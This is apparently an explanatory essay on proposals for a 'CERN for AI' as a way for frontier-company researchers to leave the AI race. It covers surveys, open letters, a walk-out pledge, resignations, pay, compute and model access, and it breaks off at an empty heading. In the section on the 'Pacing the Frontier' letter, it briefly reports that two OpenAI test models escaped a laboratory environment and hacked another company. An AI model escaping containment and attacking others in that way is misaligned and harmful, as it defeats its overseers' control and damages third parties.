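# Could an international research body give AI researchers a way out of the AI race?

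## The AI race and the proposal for a way out

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states each develop artificial intelligence faster, or with less care, than they would if the others slowed down. A handful of private laboratories do much of the leading work, so a scientist who dislikes the race has few other places to do research on the same scale. Since 2017, a number of scientists and policy writers have proposed a public alternative, which they call a "CERN for AI". It would be an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva that European governments founded by treaty and fund jointly. Nobody appears to have built one yet, and the proposals differ a good deal in what the laboratory would do and whom it would employ.

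### The race at the end of 2026

The commercial race is between frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models of their time. In 2023, TIME's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. The policy researcher Miles Brundage says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that many companies have fairly similar capabilities, and that each keeps secrets partly to protect its competitive advantage. If a company in that position spends an extra month on safety testing, a rival may overtake it in that time.

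Competition between states is military as well as economic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) analyses it as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe, so they take similar steps. The paper identifies three dangers for a state that races. The first is that a rival may win. The second is that the race may make war more likely, because it speeds up the automation of weapons, shortens the time for decisions in a crisis and makes the balance of power harder to judge, since AI is much harder to count than missiles. Some analysts fear that AI could 
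find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers and so undermine its nuclear deterrent, though the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. The third danger is that people may lose control of AI altogether, whichever country is ahead.

American politicians and executives now talk openly about the race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who in August 2026 called for measures to "slow geopolitical rivals", and President Trump, who said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It is less clear that China is racing too. In a strict sense, a race requires each side to go faster because of the other, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence,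 meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, the race between states so far exists partly in American beliefs about China, though such beliefs can cause a real race. The race between companies seems better established.

### What counts as an exit

An exit is a researcher's move from work that contributes to the race to work that does not. Changing employers is not enough on its own. If an engineer who makes training runs cheaper at OpenAI leaves for the same job at Anthropic, just as many people are making frontier models cheaper to train as before.

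Moving to a competitor may even tighten the race. Brundage notes that companies find it hard to keep an advantage when so many people move between them. He also thinks a developer with a very clear lead could take its time over safety. Taken together, these points imply that an engineer who takes know-how to a competitor helps close a lead that might have let the developer ahead slow down. The engineer may have excellent reasons for leaving and may make the new employer more careful, but both companies would still be in the race.

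The definition depends on the work as well as the employer. A university professor whose published methods go straight into commercial models has not fully left the race either. This complicates any plan for an open public laboratory. CERN shares its results with the world, but in AI a company could start using a published shortcut within weeks.

### Where the idea came from

According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was the first to publicly suggest a "CERN for AI", at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017. Marcus argued for it that July in a New York Times op-ed, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. He had worked on AI as an academic and as a start-up founder, and he thought neither setting could produce a machine with real understanding.

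Marcus's example was reading. A machine that reads well has to parse sentences, combine their content into a store of knowledge, and infer what the writer left out. He thought any one of these was a lifetime's work for a university laboratory. Companies had the resources, but the need for quarterly results pushed them towards narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He looked "with envy" at the physicists of CERN, which had thousands of scientists, billions of dollars and tightly defined projects. OpenAI, the largest of the "open" efforts at the time, had about 50 staff. Marcus wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with the result being a public good "rather than the property of a privileged few".

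Half of this argument has not held up well, because corporate laboratories have made large advances in machine reading, however deeply their models understand a text. The other half, about who owns the results, is at least as strong as it was. Marcus does not mention a race in the op-ed, or researchers who want to leave one. He complained that companies were doing too little of the important science, whereas the later complaint is that they are doing it too fast.

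European researchers took up the idea soon afterwards. It has been a signature proposal of CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, since 2018, according to the group's *CERN for AI*. One of its best-known advocates is Holger Hoos, a professor of AI at RWTH Aachen University. In the Humboldt Foundation interview *We need a CERN for AI in Europe*, Hoos said that a large research facility would make headlines everywhere and attract talent from all over the world. For that kind of appeal, he said, "you need a beacon that is really big and bright". He was concerned with Europe's ability to attract talent, and such a facility would draw people from university departments as readily as from frontier companies, though only those from the companies would be leaving the race. In the same interview, Hoos remarked that basic research in AI often lies so close to applications that industry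 takes an interest automatically, which is the difficulty with publishing everything.

An essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, comes closest to arguing that an international body could give researchers a way out. It suggests that a publicly funded international body doing safety research could offer academics and students "an alternative career option to joining big tech firms". It also cites Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, for the view that an international institution could do safer research in a controlled setting without a profit motive. Even this proposal is mostly for people who have not yet joined a company. A student who chooses a public laboratory over OpenAI makes OpenAI's recruiting a little harder, but has not left a company job. Someone who already works at a company may have colleagues, unvested shares and unfinished work to give up, so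 a laboratory that recruits students easily could still fail to recruit that person.

The proposal for a way out combines several older arguments: Marcus's case for large-scale science, Hoos's argument about competition for talent, and the wish for a career outside the big firms. None of these authors shows that people at the frontier companies would join.

### Which versions would employ researchers

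The label "CERN for AI" now covers so much that it is uninformative by itself. *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), by the American research institute RAND, found overlapping and competing descriptions of what such an organisation would do, with no consistent opinion on its form, function or purpose. RAND reviewed CERN's history, sorted other scholars' visions into five concepts, and proposed judging the value of each with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that examines rivals, new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and buyers. This tool helps correct a romantic view of CERN by drawing attention to practical constraints, such as a new laboratory having to get chips and researchers from the same suppliers as much richer organisations.

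A researcher looking for a way out needs to know whether any such concept includes a job, and whether that job is outside the race. The published proposals differ considerably on these questions.

The most drastic proposal is the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which TIME presented in 2023. MAGIC would be the world's only facility for advanced AI research, with a mandate to put safety first, and the most dangerous kinds of work would be illegal anywhere else. It would employ researchers, but it would hardly offer them a way out of the race, because the ban would end the race at that level and leave them nowhere else to do such work. The difficulty is getting states to agree to the ban, which would be a greater achievement than setting up the laboratory.

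In Brundage's version, a small but growing coalition of companies and countries first designs secure chips and data centres, then works jointly on safety, then builds AI well beyond human level and distributes its benefits around the world. Over time the project becomes the leading developer. He leaves open whether it would start from scratch or build on existing companies. This matters a great deal for researchers who want to leave the race, because if companies pooled their efforts, a researcher might join the project without changing employers. The work might also be more secretive than the comparison with CERN suggests, since Brundage wants to test dividing up knowledge of key methods so that one leak or defection reveals only part of them. Until the project is far ahead, it would be another developer trying to stay ahead of those outside it. He acknowledges that the idea lacks a detailed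 plan that fits the incentives of companies and governments, and he calls his version one scenario among many.

A laboratory that did only safety research, the version Chatham House discusses most fully, would most clearly give researchers a way out of the race. It would have its own staff and compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models), and it would not need to build frontier models. But to study the most capable systems, it would depend on companies for access to their models and training data, and the companies have commercial reasons not to share them.

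It is harder to tell whether the European proposals offer a way out of the race or a way to compete in it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution that would "bring together the brightest minds" and give them research autonomy to build AI that people can trust, which sounds like a place for people leaving the race. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a viewpoint by Hoos and his colleague Morten Irgens that the European Union needs a similar centre "to compete globally" and regain technological sovereignty. In Italy the Democratic Party supports a manifesto by the physicist Giorgio Parisi, and a party official, Stefania Bonaldi, describes the plan in Il Riformista's *CERN per l'IA, Bonaldi* as a third way between the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*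 (2025) cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents, but CERN does physics that nobody sells, while Airbus grew out of a European effort to compete with American aircraft makers. A researcher who left a company in California for an AI institution modelled on Airbus would still be in the race, working for a competitor.

Some projects described as a "CERN for AI" involve hardly any research posts. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has applied the comparison to large data centres, which mainly need people to run them. Hoos and Irgens object in *The European Commission is playing with words* that such initiatives fall far short of what is needed. GCSP lists two further possibilities, a distributed network and a cooperative fund. Either could help researchers who already have a university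 post, and grants might pay for some new posts. But a scientist who resigns from a frontier company can work for a network only if one of its members is hiring.

### Laboratories and assessment bodies

International bodies for AI science already exist, but they are assessment bodies, which review existing research for governments and employ few or no researchers to do new work. The best-known example in any field is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In AI, there are the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. People who contribute to such assessments generally keep their existing jobs.

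In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, a paper in a series from the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier argues that research on AI risks belongs at the international level and draws lessons from both CERN and the IPCC. A laboratory like CERN does experiments, while an assessment body like the IPCC works out what the experiments show together and tells governments. The assessment body can also lend scientific authority to a warning that a company would prefer to play down. Frazier describes a cycle combining the two kinds of work, in which research on risks leads to recommendations, regulation puts them into effect, and regulation then funds research into the remaining questions.

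An assessment body may well affect the race more than a laboratory would. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It cites the agreements that protect the ozone layer, in which states first reached a political agreement and then tightened the controls through expert-led reviews. This is a fair argument about how to govern AI, but such an agency would do little for someone who wants to leave a frontier company and carry on doing research. Even a purely scholarly body can be tiny. The Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* proposes an institute with roughly fourteen resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year. The institute would study actors, incentives and institutions, so most people who train models would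 not be qualified for its few posts.

### Four conditions

Only a laboratory with its own research staff could take in more than a few researchers. No such laboratory exists for AI, so the evidence on whether one would work has to come from related cases: the international physics laboratories founded after 1945, the programmes that paid Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, and the departures of AI researchers so far. For the proposal to succeed, four things have to be true.

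1. Enough researchers want to leave. Disliking the race is weaker than wanting to quit, and some who dislike it will prefer to stay and argue from the inside.
2. The offer is good enough. Researchers will compare it with the best other job they could get. Chatham House warns that public bodies may attract fewer people if they lag behind in access to the most capable systems.
3. The institution is neutral and lasting. Someone who leaves one country's race should not discover that the new employer serves another's, or that its funding ends with the next change of government. CERN's status as an intergovernmental organisation gives it some protection, and a laboratory for AI would face stronger pressures.
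4. Departures slow the race or make it safer. Companies can hire replacements, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. If the most cautious people are the first to go, their old employers may become less careful. A laboratory could give several hundred scientists better working lives and leave the race just as fast as it was.

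## Which AI researchers want to leave, and what keeps them

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking the staff of frontier companies whether they would leave for a public laboratory. Existing surveys cover related subjects, such as which organisations AI researchers trust, whether they would work for the military, and how much the technology worries them. Company staff have also shown their views by signing letters, protesting against contracts and, in a few cases, resigning.

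A public laboratory would suit researchers who want to stop taking part in the AI race, but it would offer much less to those who like their current jobs and only want everyone to slow down.

### Trust in institutions, and military work

In 2019 social scientists surveyed 524 people who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences and asked whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. They overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons.

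This is encouraging for the proposal, because an intergovernmental laboratory would be an international scientific organisation. But people can trust an organisation to serve the public without wanting to work for it, and many conference authors are academics, who have no company job to leave.

Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed people with AI skills at American companies for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University. They emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020 and got 160 responses. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* reports how respondents felt about working on an AI project funded by the US Department of Defense. About 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. Those in favour were attracted mostly by interesting research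 and the chance to do good. The most common reasons against were discomfort with how the department would use the technology and concern about causing harm. People were more willing if the project was humanitarian or if the money paid only for basic research.

Respondents considered their own employer and academia the most trustworthy developers of AI in the public interest. This is evidence against the idea that company researchers are looking for a way out, since someone who trusts their employer that much has little reason to leave. But the response rate was 4%, so none of the percentages are very reliable. Aiken and colleagues, who call the results a first step, found that their respondents resembled the wider workforce in location, size of employer and type of work, but they could not tell whether the people who ignored the email had different attitudes.

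Between December 2020 and April 2021, RAND ran a larger survey of 1,178 software engineers from defence contractors, Silicon Valley and the alumni of computer science universities. Executive Gov (2022), a news site about government contracting, reports that at least 33% of respondents from three large software companies felt uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compared the two surveys and concluded that most technology professionals in both were comfortable with Defense Department work and willing to do it.

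Around 2020, a substantial minority of AI researchers had objections, many of them to particular uses of AI. An engineer who refuses to work on weapons can often move to another team in the same company. That engineer would need a treaty laboratory only if the company put all its models to military use, or if the engineer came to object to the models themselves.

All three surveys were done before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and before most of the commercial race. A respondent in 2020 could see a large technology company as a fairly ordinary place to do research. Few respondents would have had to consider whether their own daily work might be dangerous.

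### What researchers have said since

Later surveys focus more on the technology itself and find widespread concern. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts found that 86% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about disinformation such as deepfakes, 79% about the manipulation of public opinion, 73% about AI-enabled biological weapons, and 73% about AI helping authoritarian rulers control populations. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an essay from May 2026, cites these figures and remarks that many concerned researchers continue to advance the technology anyway.

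*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, 2026) is probably the largest survey so far, covering more than 4,000 AI researchers. The team suspected that a few powerful voices dominated the public debate, and wanted to know whether that debate, or the priorities of technology companies, represented what researchers think. The survey sampled the whole profession, but the people an international laboratory would have to draw away from the race work for a handful of companies.

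*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is the best recent evidence on how those people differ from everyone else, though it draws on only 25 interviews. These were in-depth conversations with experts about recursive improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Researchers at frontier companies regularly discussed it with colleagues, with their superiors' encouragement, while academics were systematically sceptical. Even so, the interviewees tended to agree that automated AI research was a high-priority risk, because it would speed up all the other risks.

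If these interviews are typical, a laboratory would find it easier to hire university researchers than company researchers, who have more to give up. But company researchers are also more convinced of the danger that makes leaving urgent.

The interviewees also doubted the value of red lines, meaning fixed limits that developers promise not to cross, and preferred measures that make AI development more transparent. People who prefer transparency presumably expect the companies to continue, with outsiders able to see what they are doing. This attitude is quite different from wanting to quit, but a sample of 25 people is too small to show how common it is.

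### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. An early copy has 1,171 signatures, and Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives a count of 1,224 a day after publication. The statement is the best available evidence of what people inside the frontier companies want.

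The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and several of his co-founders. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief scientist and chief research officer of OpenAI, also signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* also lists Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines among the signatories' employers. Two non-profit groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

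The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thinks this narrow request explains much of the letter's success, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the risks are or whether it is time to act.

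The personal comments under the letter show wide disagreement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that no single actor is willing to stop. The Decoder quotes others who were much more reserved. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

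Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that the letter came about a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company. OpenAI told her that it agreed with potentially pacing development, and Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. Because both companies took these positions, their employees risked very little by signing. The thousand signatures are therefore good evidence that the letter's view is widely held, but only weak evidence that the signers would make a personal sacrifice for it.

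The letter is almost entirely a call for everyone to slow down together if that becomes necessary. Its signatories mainly object that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and moving to a public laboratory would not relieve that pressure. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to begin designing the mechanisms for a slowdown voluntarily, before the government gets involved. A later commentary, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), proposes that the United States and China each put human inspectors inside the other's frontier companies. Under that plan, researchers would stay at their companies but work under new rules about what they may train.

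Checking whether a rival has really stopped a training run is a research problem, and somebody has to develop the tools for it. A laboratory that worked on such problems might attract signatories of the letter who would never move for general science, though none of them has publicly offered to go.

### A pledge to walk out together

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, the May 2026 essay that cites the AI Impacts figures, proposes a conditional promise that would test people's willingness to act. Each researcher who signs would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier company sign. The essay doesn't specify N or K. Ideally, the companies would be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

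The condition is meant to address researchers' fear of acting alone. Someone who stops work alone bears all the consequences and may change nothing, and if only one company's staff stop, its rivals gain ground. Under the pledge, nobody has to act until enough people at every company have signed. Until then, a secure website would keep the names confidential and publish only the number of signatures at each company, without naming the companies. The pledge was inspired partly by synthetic biologists who voluntarily halted their own work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

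Walking away could mean taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, or coming to the office but refusing to do anything except safety work. The pledge is for a temporary strike meant to slow everyone down and give governments time to act, and it doesn't require anyone to resign for good.

Nobody seems to have launched the project. The author could not lead it and offered it to anyone who would, starting with a survey of staff at frontier AI companies on which version they might sign and what would stop them. That survey would be more informative than another one about risk because it would cover what people are prepared to do. It would be difficult to run, since the organisers would have to confirm that respondents work at the companies without the companies finding out who they are, and the author knows of no risk-free way to check a work email address.

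A treaty laboratory could use the same approach, taking conditional acceptances and opening its posts only once a certain number of people from each company had accepted. This would reassure researchers who fear being the only one to leave, though it would not make up for lost income. No published proposal for a CERN for AI seems to include this.

### A researcher who left

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry altogether. He had already tried a more careful competitor before giving up on the industry. Anthropic's reputation for safety had helped draw him there from OpenAI,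 according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

He complained more about the race than about misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors (Mills 2026, *Scoop*), but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

Coxon also wanted everyone to slow down. He hoped that American companies would agree on a pace, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he thought even a temporary pause in improving models' capabilities could be necessary. He accepted that his own resignation would not slow the race. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed the long version of his thread in Turkish. In its final appeal, he asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or use the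 moment to demand different conditions, rather than simply telling them to resign.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger is still there, although they had much the same view of the danger. Surveying researchers about how dangerous they think AI is will therefore not show how many of them a laboratory could hire.

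### Protests over military contracts

In protests over military work, too, more employees have objected than left. The best-known protest was against Google's contract for Project Maven, a Defense Department programme to detect and classify objects in images. In 2018, as Aiken and colleagues recount, thousands of employees signed a letter telling the company that it "should not be in the business of war". Staff also walked out, and several resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. The same year, some Microsoft employees called on their company to drop its bid for JEDI, the department's cloud computing project, but Microsoft kept bidding and won.

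The protests have continued. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join a union, partly to challenge the company's military ties, and that some of their colleagues had already quit. In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

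Nearly all of these people were trying to change their organisation from inside. They objected to a particular customer or use, and most wanted to keep building AI for other purposes. Some might welcome a laboratory whose founding treaty excluded military work, but only after losing the argument at their own company. Google's staff won their argument in 2018, so most of them had no reason to leave.

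### What keeps people where they are

Shares are the most visible obstacle. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, only after a period of service. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before their shares vest. He left after four, giving up whatever he would have received two months later, although he still owns shares in OpenAI. Mills notes that researchers who resigned over safety before Coxon, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. There are too few cases to establish whether departures cluster after vesting dates, as one would expect. An international laboratory that wanted a particular researcher could wait for the vesting date or pay compensation, if its member states allowed it to.

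A visa can be a harder constraint than shares, because savings can't remove it. Someone in the United States on an H-1B, a work visa that an employer sponsors, has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing the job. The pledge proposal lists visas among the likely barriers and cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated elsewhere, though some of them now have permanent residence or citizenship. There seems to be no public case of a researcher who stayed at a frontier company only because of a visa, but this is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because people in that position have good reason to keep quiet. A laboratory in Europe could hire them, but they would have to leave the country where they had settled.

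Confidentiality terms have made it harder for people to leave in at least one well-documented case. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, refused to sign when he left, and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former staff from the promise not to criticise it. Trade secrecy still applies to researchers who leave. A researcher who moves to an open laboratory is not allowed to bring the former employer's unpublished methods, and could have trouble proving that a similar idea came from somewhere else.

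Security clearances could become an obstacle to leaving if governments take a larger part in frontier AI. People with access to classified information usually have to report foreign contacts and submit their writing for review, and either rule would make it awkward to join a laboratory whose member states include rivals of their own country. There seems to be no recorded case of a clearance preventing an AI researcher from leaving a frontier company.

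Travel limits mainly affect researchers in China. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards The Information reported that some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had had to hand in their passports. The pledge's author also expects Chinese staff to face closer government scrutiny than Western staff for any collective action, with consequences that might go beyond losing a job. This weakens the whole proposal, because an international laboratory that could recruit freely from California but not from Hangzhou would take people from only one side of the race, and American officials would have an obvious reason to oppose it.

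Some researchers also stay because they see no reason to leave. The pledge's author mentions researchers who think that their own work is harmless, or that the benefits of advanced AI outweigh the risks. An international research body should not count them as potential recruits.

### The belief that someone worse would do it

Coxon gave a different explanation for why people who see the danger continue. In the text that Yeniçağ printed, he says that many people at OpenAI have not taken the risks to heart, while people at Anthropic understand the risks well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Stanciuc similarly summarises his account as saying that researchers carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop.

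The argument for staying is that somebody will build the technology whether or not a particular researcher takes part. If the researcher leaves, a less careful person will take over the job or a less careful rival company will pull ahead. The argument also assumes that the researcher's care makes a difference while they stay. This last step is quite plausible for a researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour and can delay a release. It is much less plausible for an engineer who makes training runs faster, since a careful person and a careless one may speed them up by the same amount.

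Coxon rejected the argument's starting point. He thought that accepting the race and trying to win it was an arrogant gamble, one that requires extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. He also told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. His criticism has some force, because people in every company can believe that they are the careful ones, and they cannot all be right. But it does not refute the argument, because being first may matter if a rival really is more reckless, and a researcher inside one company has no good way to check whether that is so.

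A laboratory could match a company's pay and still fail to hire people who hold this belief, because pay does not address it. They would want to know who would take over their work if they left, and whether they could still influence how companies build their models. A safety researcher might accept the move if the laboratory had reliable access to frontier models and the companies used its results. Without that access, the researchers who worry most about the race could have the strongest reason to stay in it.

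## What a public laboratory would have to offer them

Staff at frontier companies already have high pay, ample computing power and early access to the best models. To recruit them, a public laboratory would have to make up for whatever they lose by leaving. It could compete on all three, and also on the quality of its research questions, freedom to publish and good colleagues. Much of the evidence on what AI researchers value comes from people who left Google between 2023 and 2026, nearly all of them for other companies. Their accounts show what makes such people change jobs, but none of them was choosing between a company and a treaty laboratory.

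### Two departures from Google

In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic within a day of each other, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026). Neither man left the AI race, since both joined competitors. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and co-led work on Gemini, Google's main AI model. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

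More is public about the circumstances of Shazeer's move. He had left Google once before, in 2021, to found the chatbot company Character.AI. The Standard's *Google Gemini co lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO bound OpenAI* says that Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him and his team back. Bloomberg's *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic* reports that, shortly before he announced his departure, Google took computing power from one of his projects and gave it to a DeepMind team in London. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Google wanted its teams to collaborate more and to streamline pretraining. Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* adds that Shazeer wrote a note telling one of his teams about the cut.

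The timing suggests that compute mattered but does not prove it, and Shazeer did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. OpenAI also had a financial attraction. As Love and colleagues point out, OpenAI and Anthropic were both close to selling shares to the public, so even a wealthy Google employee could hope for a rare payday by joining before then. Still, $2.7 billion kept Shazeer at Google for less than two years, which is some evidence that money alone doesn't hold a researcher of his standing.

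Jumper's motives are less clear. Outlook Business' *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic* reports that British non-compete terms will probably keep him from starting at Anthropic until 2027, so he seems to have wanted the job enough to wait for it. He is the kind of scientist that a public laboratory for AI in science would hope to hire. He chose a frontier company, but there was no public laboratory of comparable size that he could have joined instead. Non-compete terms normally stop people from working for a competitor, so a laboratory that sold nothing might have been able to hire him sooner, if Google agreed that it was not a competitor.

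### Compute, and who controls it

Andrew Dai has given a much more direct account of why he left Google. In the summer of 2025 he photographed a board game he was playing and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. Dai wanted to build AI that understands images better, but he concluded that he would never get enough computing power for it at Google, so he left to found a start-up, Elorian. He tells the story in *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), a Bloomberg article that ran in the Los Angeles Times.

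Google makes its own AI chips and has agreed to share them with other companies, including Anthropic, yet its own researchers have to queue for them behind paying customers and Gemini. Dai says a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, so some people abandoned their work. Researchers who want more compute therefore often choose short-term questions that might improve the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said people who joined the big training run could expect compute and promotion, while those who stayed out might get no chips.

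Researchers seem to care at least as much about controlling their compute as about how much they have. Anna Goldie told Bloomberg that Google offered her more computing power to stay. She left anyway and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised $335 million. She says it has about as much compute as Google had offered her, and that she no longer needs permission from "like 10 layers above me". A 2025 analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire, cited by Outlook Business, found that DeepMind engineers were nearly 11 times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, although Anthropic gets some of its chips from Google. Anthropic's shares probably explain part of that ratio.

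A public laboratory could compete for researchers by promising each team control of a fixed amount of compute for several years, with none of it diverted to product launches. That would be better than what Dai describes at Google, but only about as good as what a founder gets. According to Fortune, David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, raised $1.1 billion in the first funding round of his London start-up. Researchers frustrated with a company's priorities can already go to investors, who offer compute, control and shares together.

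CERN has never had competition of this kind. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* (2024), which preceded its institutional blueprint, says that CERN employs about 70% of leading particle physicists. That figure must include visitors, because universities pay most of the physicists who use CERN's accelerators. They go to Geneva because nobody else has a collider as powerful. In AI, the companies have the most powerful computers, and a new laboratory would start with a smaller one.

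### Pay

A public laboratory cannot offer researchers shares, and the largest sums come from shares. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations wrote that frontier companies such as Google DeepMind were offering top researchers millions of dollars in equity. Outlook Business reports that Anthropic recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion.

The laboratory could still pay well in cash. The Centre's budget allows an average of €500,000 a year for each of 3,000 staff. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the 2025 proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and others, also includes "substantial salaries" to attract people, but gives no figure. An average of €500,000 would be extraordinary for a public institution, and the member states would have to defend it to taxpayers and to their university professors.

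A public laboratory may not need to match company pay in full. Someone who wants to leave the race, as Jacob Coxon did, may accept a financial loss to do so. The loss people can afford depends on what they already own. A senior researcher whose shares have vested could take a public salary without much hardship, while a younger colleague paying rent in San Francisco might find it impossible. A laboratory on ordinary public pay would therefore probably recruit senior company researchers and people from universities, but miss many of the companies' less senior researchers.

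### Access to the most capable models

Staff at a frontier company can study a model before its release, and some can inspect its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An outside laboratory can usually do neither. According to the *Blueprint*, a country that buys access to closed models stays several months behind, and the provider can restrict or cut off the service.

The laboratory could instead use open models, whose weights anyone can download. The *Blueprint* estimates that open models generally trail the best closed models by more than six months, though some trail by about three months on certain capabilities. The lag could grow, because the *Blueprint* also predicts that national security agencies will push against the release of open models once they become dangerous enough.

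A six-month delay in getting access to a model would matter little to a theorist but much more to someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour. By the time the laboratory had the model, the company might already have released it to millions of people and started training the next one. To recruit that person, the laboratory would need agreements with companies for access before release. This access would cost little compared with a training cluster, but money alone would not be enough, because the companies would have to consent or governments would have to require it.

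### Research questions and freedom to publish

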